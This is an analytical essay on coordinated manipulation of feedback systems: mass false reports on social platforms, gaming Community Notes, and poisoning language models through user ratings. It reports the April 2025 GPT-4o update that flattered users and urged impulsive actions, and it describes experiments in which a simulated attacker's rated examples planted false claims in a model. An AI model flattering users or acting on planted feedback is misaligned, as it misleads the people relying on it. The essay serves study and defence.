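Reporting a post on a social network also challenges a decision, because it asks the platform to reconsider leaving the post up. Anyone can report a post, even with no connection to the author or stake in the outcome. Brigading is when a group coordinates its reports and makes them look independent.

### From a report to a suspension

In a typical attack, members of a group report one or more of the target's posts for breaking a rule. The platform's software counts these reports or combines them with its own assessment of the post. If the result passes a threshold, the software removes the post, shows it to fewer people or suspends the account. The author then has to appeal to get the decision reversed.

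Each attacker spends a few seconds filing a false report, while the author may lose her audience and income until somebody restores the account. She may also struggle to reach a human. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. If the platform trains its software on the outcomes, false reports can affect later decisions.

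### Why copied reports mislead

Suppose the odds that a post breaks the rules are 1 to 1,000, and each independent report multiplies them by 20. Five independent reports give

(1/1,000) × 20⁵ = 3,200,

or odds of 3,200 to 1, so removing the post is reasonable. But if one person sent all five from different accounts, the last four add no information. The odds are then only 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. Software that removes any post with five reports treats the two cases alike.

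Even rare campaigns can make the number of reports an unreliable sign that a post breaks the rules. Suppose a platform has a million innocent posts and 1,000 that break the rules, and five people read each post. Each reader independently reports 40% of the bad posts and 2% of the innocent ones. All five readers report about ten of the bad posts (1,000 × 0.4⁵) and almost none of the innocent ones, so the odds that a post with five reports is bad are about 3,200 to 1. If brigades then send five false reports against each of just ten innocent posts, those odds fall to roughly even.

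Raising the threshold to 50 reports would stop small groups but not someone with 50 accounts. It would also leave up many harmful posts that few people see.

### Campaigns for politics and money

*Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other government critics to get them removed from Facebook. Its members submitted hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets. Gleicher, then Meta's head of security policy, calls this mass reporting and uses "brigading" for mass comments and posts that harass or silence people. He doesn't say how many targets lost their accounts. The network relied mainly on real and duplicate accounts, so checking that each reporter was a real person would not have been enough to stop it.

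A more recent case came to light because a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish progress reports on covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says the operations appeared to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Their tactics included reporting dissidents' accounts for invented violations, sometimes with fake evidence. Operators also forged US county court documents as part of a plan to get material taken down, but never fully carried it out, according to Taiwan News. Much of this evidence comes from the user's progress reports, which may be exaggerated, and it doesn't establish how many dissidents lost accounts.

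Other attackers want money. In September 2026, Bradbury's *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* described scammers who file false copyright complaints against Instagram users and charge to withdraw them. They exploit an automated system that penalises accounts for repeated strikes, according to *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (The News International, 2026). One victim with more than 1.5 million followers paid $50 to get his account back. Someone who earns a living on Instagram may lose less money by paying $50 than by waiting for an appeal. This scam may not need a crowd if one person can file enough complaints to reach the strike limit.

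### Who gets reported and how often it works

There is little public evidence on how the number of reports affects removals. Outsiders often can't tell who removed a post, let alone how many people had reported it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), for example, treats every comment that disappeared as a possible removal, even though some commenters may have deleted their own.

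The closest measurement comes from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site where human inspectors checked reports. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compares the number of reports each user made with the number that inspectors upheld. The two were highly correlated, which suggests that most people reported honestly even though the site didn't penalise false reports. But a few coordinated campaigns are enough to make a simple count of reports unreliable, even though they would barely affect a correlation across all users.

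Research on victims relies mainly on their own accounts. For *The assemblages of flagging and de-platforming against marginalised content creators* (2023), Are interviewed 12 creators in five countries who had lost access to Instagram or TikTok and believed malicious reports were responsible. They described emotional and financial harm. Since the study selected people who held this belief, it can't show how common such attacks are. In *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interviewee recalls groups of trolls on sites such as Reddit working together to suspend accounts they felt did not belong in a community.

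Victims of mass reporting often have no way to prove it. Are (2024) notes in *Flagging as a silencing tool* that people who lose their accounts can't be sure whether reports caused it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to say, where relevant, whether a notice prompted a decision, but not how many notices arrived or when. Telling an affected user that 300 reports arrived within ten minutes would give her much better grounds for an appeal. It would also help a brigade estimate how many reports trigger automated action, though it can already learn a lot from which of its attacks succeed.

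### Giving reporters different weights

A platform can give more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017) models each user's chance of flagging a false story and chance of leaving a true one alone. For posts that break a platform's rules, the same idea gives

strength of a report = chance of reporting a bad post / chance of reporting an innocent post.

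Someone who reports 40% of bad posts and 2% of innocent ones has a strength of 20, the ratio of the two rates. Someone who reports 40% of both, perhaps because she reports people she dislikes, has a strength of 1. Five reports from people like her would leave the odds that a post is bad at 1 to 1,000.

New accounts have no record, so the platform might start them near 1. That makes new fake accounts less useful, but it also gives less weight to reports from an honest newcomer who joined to report abuse against her. Attackers can also earn a good record by reporting obvious spam for months, then use it against one target.

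The platform can also check whether reports are independent. If the same 40 accounts repeatedly report the same people within minutes of one another, the software can count their reports as closer to one report than 40. The platform should be cautious about punishing these accounts, though, because people can report the same post together without coordinating, as when members of a fan club see it at the same time. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) describes a survey in which some respondents wanted platforms to check that each report came from a human and was not politically motivated. Motive is much harder to check, and a politically motivated report can still be correct.

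### Trusted flaggers and suspensions in EU law

Article 22 of the Digital Services Act lets national regulators approve organisations as "trusted flaggers" for their expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. Platforms must prioritise the notices these organisations send about illegal content in their field. Trusted flaggers publish yearly reports on their notices. If one sends a platform many inaccurate notices, the platform must tell the regulator, which can suspend or revoke the organisation's trusted flagger status.

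The platform reviews a priority notice sooner but doesn't have to accept it. Priority helps keep a serious notice from getting stuck behind thousands of false ones, but it doesn't protect the person those false notices target. It also gives abusers a reason to steal or imitate approved status, as they might the authority of a county court.

Article 23 requires a platform to stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform has to consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the total, the seriousness of the abuse and, where possible, the sender's intention. The share matters because 36 unfounded notices would be 0.9% of an organisation's 4,000 but 90% of a person's 40. The platform must do the same with appeals from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones.

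These suspensions work against accounts that frequently send false notices, but they do little against a thousand accounts that each send one. The article also covers only notices of illegal content, so a brigade can avoid it by accusing its target of breaking the platform's own rules. It does cover false copyright complaints, because they allege something illegal.

### Requiring agreement between opponents

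Community Notes, a fact-checking system on X, uses a different defence against one-sided crowds. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The public sees a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core model, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

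μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating level, i_u is how generous the user is, and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. The last term reflects viewpoint, where f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale that the software infers from past ratings. This scale usually corresponds to political leaning. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values, and publishes the note only if i_n is above 0.40.

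The table shows the value that i_n approaches in this model as ratings accumulate, for raters with average generosity and fixed positions of −0.5 or +0.5. It uses μ = 0.17 and the penalties given in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

| Ratings the note receives | i_n approaches | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| One side says helpful, the other doesn't rate it | 0.37 | No |
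| One side says helpful, an equal number on the other say not helpful | 0.33 | No |
| Equal numbers on both sides say helpful | 0.83 | Yes |

The note in the first row would not be published even with another thousand supporters from the same side. The model penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n, so it attributes more of the one-sided support to viewpoint. This protection is weaker when the supporters are closer to the middle of the scale, so X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

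### How well the agreement rule resists attack

Community Notes is vulnerable because one group can run accounts that appear to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, tested this in simulations on the system's public data. Fewer than ten extra ratings per note could push up to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median over the threshold, but no notes that scored low enough to count as "not helpful". The estimated cost was about $30 per note, almost all of it for maintaining ten accounts with verified phone numbers.

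The test covered only the core model. X has other safeguards, including software that looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings. In response to this research, X also began recalculating a note's score using only ratings it had requested from contributors, and it withholds the note if this score differs too much from the original. If X asked 1% of eligible raters, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to around $3,000.

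Coordinated raters can also suppress good notes. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated group of about 20% of raters could block every helpful note on one side of the political scale without affecting the other side. When honest raters were polarised or tended to rate notes from their own side, a group of as few as 5% of raters could block 90% of the notes it targeted. In the dataset used to calibrate the simulations, 5% would be about 58,000 accounts, so suppressing a whole side takes far more accounts than promoting one note.

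A few very active raters already have a lot of influence over Community Notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran the algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. That removed 4,587 of 152,565 public notes, or 3%. These ten may be sincere, but an attacker would gain from taking over their accounts.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes weighting each rater by how well their past ratings track note quality, after allowing for viewpoint. In simulations, groups of 10 to 80 raters marked down good notes from the opposing side. With the weights, the targeted notes' scores moved 8–39% less than under the standard model. The attackers already had established rating records, so their past behaviour gave only a limited indication of the attack.

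A platform could apply the agreement rule to removals, so that no political camp could get a post taken down on its own. But the rule would not protect people whom both camps dislike, which matters for the marginalised creators in Are's research. It would also be slow. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published only 8.3% of submitted notes, after an average delay of 26 hours, which is too long to leave up a credible threat of violence.

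Random sampling seems easier to adapt. When a post attracts a surge of reports, the platform could show it to randomly chosen users and ask whether it breaks a particular rule. A brigade can't control who is chosen, though some of its members could still be picked if it controlled a large share of all accounts.

### When the outrage is real

Genuine reports also come in bursts. Suppose someone posts a threat against a teacher, a parents' group shares it, and 2,000 people report it within an hour. The timing looks like a brigade's, but ignoring the reports would leave a real threat online.

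All 2,000 reports concern the same post, so one trained reviewer can resolve them in a few minutes without working out how independent the reporters are, whereas 2,000 appeals against different refusals each need a separate reading. The platform should therefore use the number of reports only to decide how soon a person looks at the post, and that person should decide whether it stays up based on its content. If the possible harm is serious, the platform can hide the post until the review. A brigade could exploit this to silence someone just before an election, so the review has to happen quickly. Once a reviewer has cleared the post, further reports on the same ground should not hide it again.

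Punishing people who file reports requires more evidence than discounting their reports. Coordination is not an offence in itself under either Gleicher's definition of mass reporting, which covers efforts to get something taken down incorrectly, or Article 23, which covers unfounded notices.

In October 2026, Meta's security systems suspended the Instagram account of the American protest movement "No Kings" after a Claude tool accessed profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid bursts. *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) reports that organisers and attendees could not reach the account for more than an hour. Meta apologised for the error. No reporting campaign was involved, but software that looks for synchronised reports could make a similar mistake, because real movements also act in bursts and use AI tools. If a platform discounts such reports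 without suspending the accounts that sent them, a reviewer can still act on a valid complaint, and the platform avoids silencing people who may have done nothing wrong.

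## Coordinated feedback to AI systems that learn from challenges

A false report or a baseless appeal normally affects one post or one case. If the system learns from reports and appeals, that submission can also change how the system treats everybody else. Honest corrections spread the same way, so one person's complaint can spare thousands of others the same mistake.

### How a correction becomes training data

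A chatbot user who gets a bad answer can press a thumbs-down button, choose a better answer from a pair or type a correction. The company stores these judgments in a preference dataset. It can train the chatbot on them directly, or first train a reward model, a second program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The chatbot then writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

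A standard reward model assumes that people choose the better answer more often but not always:

chance of preferring answer 1 = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. If 73 of 100 users prefer answer 1, training puts its score about 1 point higher. If an organised group then adds 100 votes for answer 2, answer 1 has only 73 votes out of 200. Its score falls to 0.55 points below the other, and every user becomes more likely to see answer 2.

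Other automated systems can learn from challenges. Suppose reviewers keep granting loans on appeal to seasonal workers with long records of paying on time. If the lender trains its next scoring model on those reversals, later applicants like them may not need to appeal. But if the reversals were based on forged payslips, the new model will approve applicants who bought forged payslips the first time they apply.

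Companies have good reason to keep learning from users despite this risk. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers that a model revised using a person's feedback with answers it revised from the conversation alone. As its title indicates, the paper argues that people supply information the model cannot find by itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

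Feedback can distort a model even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including this one, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the flattery worse.

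Giving more weight to user ratings can favor flattery even when every user rates honestly. Suppose a user describes a rash plan to quit his job. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share w of the total, the candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w passes about 43%.

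OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the training signal, it relied on what people liked at the time.

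OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version of the model on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to let behaviour problems block future launches even when user trials went well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice people soon regret, though people can stay satisfied with bad advice for years.

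### How small a group can steer a system

In algorithmic collective action, people coordinate changes to the data they supply to steer a model. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, calculate how large such a group must be. Their main example is a platform for freelancers whose software tags people with skills based on their résumés. A group wants the software to tag any résumé containing an unusual dash as "database administrator". Its members add the dash to their own résumés and change their recorded tags to match, and the platform trains on everyone's data.

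If the software fits the data exactly, then

success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ.

α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already look like the marked ones. Δ is the largest margin by which some other tag is more likely than the group's chosen tag for a marked résumé, based on the ordinary data.

The bound comes from comparing the group's data with everyone else's. The software gives a marked résumé the group's tag if the group's examples outweigh the ordinary evidence for another tag. The group supplies a share α of all data, all of it marked. Everyone else supplies 1 − α, but only a fraction ξ of that looks marked, and it favours another tag by at most Δ. The software can therefore give another tag to at most ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ of the marked résumés.

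The table shows the guaranteed success rate when Δ is 1, the hardest case for the group.

| Ordinary résumés that already look marked | Group is 0.5% of the data | Group is 1% | Group is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | No guarantee | 1% | 91% |

A small group can therefore succeed by choosing a mark that hardly anyone else uses. The guarantee is weaker if the software fits the data less exactly. Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of the analysis in a 2024 revision.

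They also did more than 2,000 training runs on real freelancers' résumés, with simulated groups. Groups that changed both text and tags succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the 25,000 training résumés, or fewer than 125. Groups that could change only the text needed about 10% of the people who already had the target tag, or roughly 250 to 1,250 résumés, depending on the tag. Even then, the software included the tag among a person's skills but did not reliably rank it first.

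A right to correct one's own tag gives a group the more powerful method. The platform can reduce the risk by checking corrections before training on them, but that takes staff time.

Real groups also have to persuade people to join. Suppose each member loses c by taking part and gains S if the group succeeds, while outsiders get a fraction γ of that benefit. A person gains by joining only if S − c > γS, or S > c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, nobody gains by joining until S exceeds 0.5. Someone who controls 125 fake accounts doesn't have to recruit anyone, so attackers may find it easier to organise than workers with a real grievance do.

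Later research makes the model more realistic. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how a group can use the data it sees to estimate its effect before it risks acting. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives bounds on a group's success when its members coordinate imperfectly. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) covers several groups acting on one system at once, and gives bounds that each group can compute with only partial knowledge of the others.

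### Changing a language model through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user with no special access could change a language model for everybody using only prompts and ratings of the model's own answers. Such ratings seem to give a user much less control than editing a résumé and its tag.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of which came from a simulated attacker promoting an invented animal. The model preferred the false claims on 5% of test questions before training and on 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so a company that checked only for a loss of general ability would have missed the change.

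Adding ordinary ratings weakened the attack only modestly. In a test with false financial news, 1,000 examples from the attacker and 2,000 ordinary ones led the model to prefer the false story 85% of the time. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the attacker's share of the examples fell from a third to an eleventh, but the model still preferred the false story 73% of the time. Without the attack, the figures were about 27% and 32%, respectively.

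But the ordinary ratings were about unrelated subjects and came from data the model had already trained on, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when many honest users rate answers about the same news story. The model was also far smaller than leading chatbots, and a company may filter ratings or use only a sample of them. A later version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect also occurs with a second training method. It calls for defences against feedback that is "malicious but protocol-compliant", since the attacker uses the buttons as any user can.

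### The price of making honesty pay

In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for procedures that work even when people act in their own interest. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever others report.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example showing that adding up what people say they want is not strategyproof. Two raters judge two possible ways for a system to behave. A is worth 0.5 to each of them, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But the first rater can pretend to dislike the quality in A that the second rater values, so that A seems worth nothing to her. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system chooses B. The first rater gains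 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make one existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly. They also prove a limit on strategyproof methods, which prevent this manipulation. With k raters, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, which is 1% for 100 raters.

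The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter works badly if everyone else wants the opposite, and choosing between two fixed options works badly if both are nearly worthless to everybody. Real raters usually agree on a lot, so the typical loss should be much smaller than the worst case.

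Extra assumptions make a better compromise possible. Suppose five raters want a chatbot's caution set at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 5, and the rater who wants 8 can raise it to 5.4 by claiming to want 10. If the company uses the median instead, which is also 5, exaggerating doesn't change the result. She could change it only by claiming to want less than 5, which would move the median further from 8.

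Kleine Buening and colleagues apply a median to each quality that raters care about and allow for uncertainty in the estimates. They assume that the system can adjust each quality independently, for example by making answers more cautious without making them longer. The most a rater can gain by lying is then roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of ratings from each person, so quadrupling n roughly halves the possible gain.

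The shortfall in welfare has a bound that grows roughly with

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many ratings to keep the second term from growing. A company can ask paid annotators for that many ratings, but not users who rarely press thumbs-down.

The guarantee also applies only to a rater acting alone. If the rater who wants 8 opens four more accounts and has each one submit 10, the median rises from 5 to 8. A system that uses the median still has to check that each account belongs to a different person.

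In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse two other strategyproof options. In one, people vote on each of the system's choices, and only the side they take counts, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. However, a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority that would suffer serious harm. In the other, the system follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. A group with 10% of the raters then has a 10% chance of getting its way and cannot improve that chance by lying. Engineers need not hold a new lottery for every answer, because a single model can reproduce the lottery's average effect.

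People who rate repeatedly can also build up a record. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies ways of weighting raters so that honest feedback earns more influence or payment over time than misreporting. As with weighted reports on social media, a patient attacker can give honest feedback until they have enough influence, then start misreporting.

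### Learning slowly from each user

A patient manipulator accepts a worse result today to mislead the system and gain later. For example, a regular customer might refuse a fair price so that the seller's software learns to charge less. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris et al., 2022) shows that delaying the system's response to feedback makes this less attractive.

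Suppose the customer can gain at most 1 in each round and values a gain in the next round at γ times the same gain today. If the software ignores what she does for D rounds, her refusal cannot help her before then. The most that misleading it could be worth to her is

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

She will not give up more than this amount today. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.42 for a delay of 30 rounds and 0.05 for a delay of 50. For a more patient customer with γ = 0.99, the delay must be about 760 rounds to bring the limit down to 0.05.

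This defense slows learning. The simplest method runs D copies of the learning algorithm in parallel, which can multiply the system's total loss from not yet knowing the best policy by up to D. Haghtalab and colleagues find that processing feedback in well-designed batches often adds to this loss instead of multiplying it.

Delaying when a system learns from feedback also delays honest corrections. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a nurse corrects it, and the company waits 50 days before its system learns from feedback. Everyone who asks in the meantime may get the wrong dose. The company can avoid much of this harm by correcting the individual answer at once and letting staff approve urgent changes after checking them. A lender can likewise reverse a mistaken refusal immediately and train its model on the reversal later, so the applicant doesn't have to wait for a remedy.

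More basically, delay does little to discourage dishonest ratings. The formula limits how much a manipulator will sacrifice today, but a dishonest thumbs-up requires almost no sacrifice. A delay may still give staff time to notice a campaign. Delay works better as a deterrent where lying means giving something up immediately, as when a customer goes without something she wanted to buy.

### Limiting any one group's influence

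Differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, also limits how much each record can influence a model. During training, the software calculates how each record would change the model, shrinks any change above a set size and adds random noise to the total. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects groups that coordinate their data to influence a model, using résumés, bank marketing records and two sets of images. With stronger privacy, a group needed a larger share of the data to succeed.

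Privacy protection does not depend on why the group is acting, so people the model harms also have to recruit more members. It also makes the company's model less accurate. Solanki and colleagues conclude that companies cannot use privacy to block large groups without making their models uncompetitive. They found no specific evidence that any company was using privacy for this purpose.

Training methods that tolerate some corrupted feedback have limits as well. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes earlier guarantees in which the error grows in proportion to the corrupted share of the data, and others in which it grows with the square root of that share. With the square root, corrupting 1% of the data adds an error proportional to 10%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing rules that resemble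 averaging with ones harder to manipulate, and modelling differences between people so that attackers cannot exploit the average.

Mixing feedback from different groups can stop any one group, organised or not, from dominating a model. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. In each pair, one model's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. On new survey questions that divide the parties, the paired models gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family.

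In a smaller test, pooling everyone's feedback cut this difference from 31.9% to 3.8%. Törnberg and colleagues ran each condition of that test only once, and a 90/10 split is deliberately extreme. Pooling also makes it harder for a small community to correct a model's errors about the community's own affairs, since the majority's ratings may outweigh what its members know.

### Attackers or affected people

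People who coordinate to steer a model may be attacking it or seeking a remedy they cannot get elsewhere. *Data Leverage* (2020) lists coordinated data poisoning, in which people deliberately supply harmful data, as one way the public can pressure technology companies. Hardt and colleagues have in mind gig workers who depend on a platform's software and have little say in how it works, and they do not regard the groups they model as adversaries. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the examples of drivers trying to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms and listeners trying to get underrepresented artists heard.

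Coordinated action does not have to make a system worse for other users. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that people could promote songs by coordinating changes to their playlists while largely preserving other users' recommendations. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) reports that small groups could make a deployed model more accurate and fairer by altering what they submit, without retraining.

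A group with a grievance can still use methods that harm others. Passengers pay the higher fares. If the résumé software gives the "database administrator" tag to anyone whose résumé contains the right dash, employers waste time on unqualified applicants, and qualified applicants without the dash lose work. This is gaming, even if the platform treats its workers badly. A group that trains the software to ignore a sensitive characteristic has a better case, because it removes a possible source of discrimination without claiming skills its members lack.

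No statistical test could always tell honest groups from dishonest ones. Suppose 125 freelancers add the same dash and change their tags to "database administrator". They may be experienced administrators whom the software keeps overlooking, or they may never have run a database. If the platform's records look the same in both cases, any test based on those records must treat them alike. A test that catches 95% of the dishonest groups will also flag 95% of the honest groups whose records look the same.

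Tests can detect coordination or unusual effects on a model. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proposes a way to detect successful tampering, but its framework does not cover attacks that add items to a dataset to create false associations, and feedback usually adds items. Even a test that covered these attacks would detect the change in the model without showing the reason for it.

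The platform therefore needs evidence from outside its records. It could give 20 of the 125 freelancers, chosen at random, a short practical exercise in database work. It could check a supposed piece of financial news against official figures. Neither approach works for questions of preference, such as how cautious a chatbot should be. For those, the platform can check that the participants are real, separate people whom the system affects, and limit each person to their share of influence.

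Those checks would be easier if groups could state openly who they were and what they wanted changed. *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes ChatGPT's feedback buttons as built to collect individual responses and discouraging collective ones. A group with a shared complaint had to submit it as separate ratings, just as an attacker would submit a false complaint.

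## Ombudsmen, auditors and advocates who see what the public cannot

Even people who state a grievance openly can't check a rule they aren't allowed to see. The lender could let a trusted intermediary check the weights the seasonal worker objects to. A trusted intermediary is a person or body that may inspect what the public may not, and act or report on the public's behalf. If the intermediary keeps the weights secret, people trying to game the rule learn nothing from the inspection. But the worker then depends on somebody whose work she can't check either.

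### De Laat's case for oversight behind closed doors

The philosopher de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, starts from the position that the public should see everything, from the training data to the way officials use a model's output. He then qualifies this in response to three objections. Published datasets would expose the people in them, published models would show tax evaders which red flags to avoid, and companies regard their models as property. Disclosing only to an oversight body sworn to secrecy largely avoids all three problems. De Laat would let such bodies demand whole databases and models, and would give affected people a full explanation of their own decisions. He would open models to the public only once they were hard to manipulate and easy to understand.

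Cofone and Strandburg, who consider the risk of gaming exaggerated, would make some information public. For example, a lender could publish its model's features and error rates and show the weights only to an overseer.

De Laat also expects individual explanations to give very little help to people trying to game a system. That is reasonable for explanations that list the main reasons for a decision. But if the rule is a weighted sum, a single explanation giving the smallest change that would have reversed the decision can reveal the whole formula. An overseer's confidentiality doesn't protect the rule if refusal letters reveal it.

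An overseer also cannot replace the person affected. If the lender's file lists 6 months in a job the applicant has held for 10, an inspector who reads only the file will not find the error.

The main types of intermediary differ in what they see and what they can do about it. The last row describes a mathematical substitute for an intermediary.

| Form | What it sees | What it may tell the person | What it can order |
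|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | The file on her case and related internal records | Its findings, sometimes with evidence edited or summarised | A binding remedy in some schemes, only a recommendation in others |
| Auditor with inside access | Whatever models, data and records the contract or law opens | Usually nothing about her own case | Nothing, unless a regulator or the company acts |
| Special advocate | The secret evidence against her | Almost nothing after reading it, unless the court agrees | Nothing, since the judge decides |
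| Cryptographic proof | Nobody outside sees the rule | Whether the promised rule produced her result | Nothing |

### Ombudsmen

An ombudsman investigates complaints about an organisation, usually for free. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman, who covers government departments, can demand documents and question witnesses much as a High Court judge can, but cannot force a department to pay. In March 2024 the office recommended compensation for women who had learned too late that their state pension age was rising. That December the government apologised for the delay in writing to them but refused to pay.

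The Financial Ombudsman Service has more power. If a consumer accepts its decision, the bank has to comply. The ombudsman can also take evidence in confidence and give the other side only an edited version or a summary. Suppose a bank closes an account because its fraud software flagged a pattern of transfers. The ombudsman can study the pattern, ask the customer what the transfers were for, and award her compensation without telling her what triggered the flag.

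This works well for individual mistakes if the ombudsman has time for each file, which is harder as complaints increase. It also depends on the organisation being candid. Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income over the year. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended improvements, but the scheme continued until the government conceded the legal point in 2019. A royal commission later found that the departments had misled the ombudsman.

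### Auditors with inside access

Auditors examine the system instead of waiting for complaints. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit cases and read the answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's inner workings and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers related material, such as training data, code and the company's own test results.

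Queries alone can miss rare failures. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses a kind of applicant who makes up 1 in 1,000 cases. An auditor who submits 500 random files has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including none of these applicants. With access to the training data, the auditor might quickly find that the lender had no records of such people. A company that knows the test cases can also correct its answers to them without fixing the fault.

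Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If she can only query the chatbot, her only evidence against pandering is that she found none in many test conversations. If she can also see the model's internal activity, she can train a classifier to guess a user's politics from it. If the classifier fails, she has stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to users' politics.

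*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This conflicts less than the titles suggest with the view that query access is insufficient, because a minimum can still be insufficient. A few well-chosen queries may help a person with a complaint prove that a lender treats similar people differently, but they can't prove that it never does.

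Deeper access makes companies worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely through an interface that never releases the model's parameters, or having them work in a secure room on the company's premises. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Even with these safeguards, some test results would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters, so somebody has to settle disputes about which requests are safe.

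Practice has lagged behind these proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of leading AI companies still rely on public information and products. When a company opens its records, the contract is rarely public, and the company can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level.

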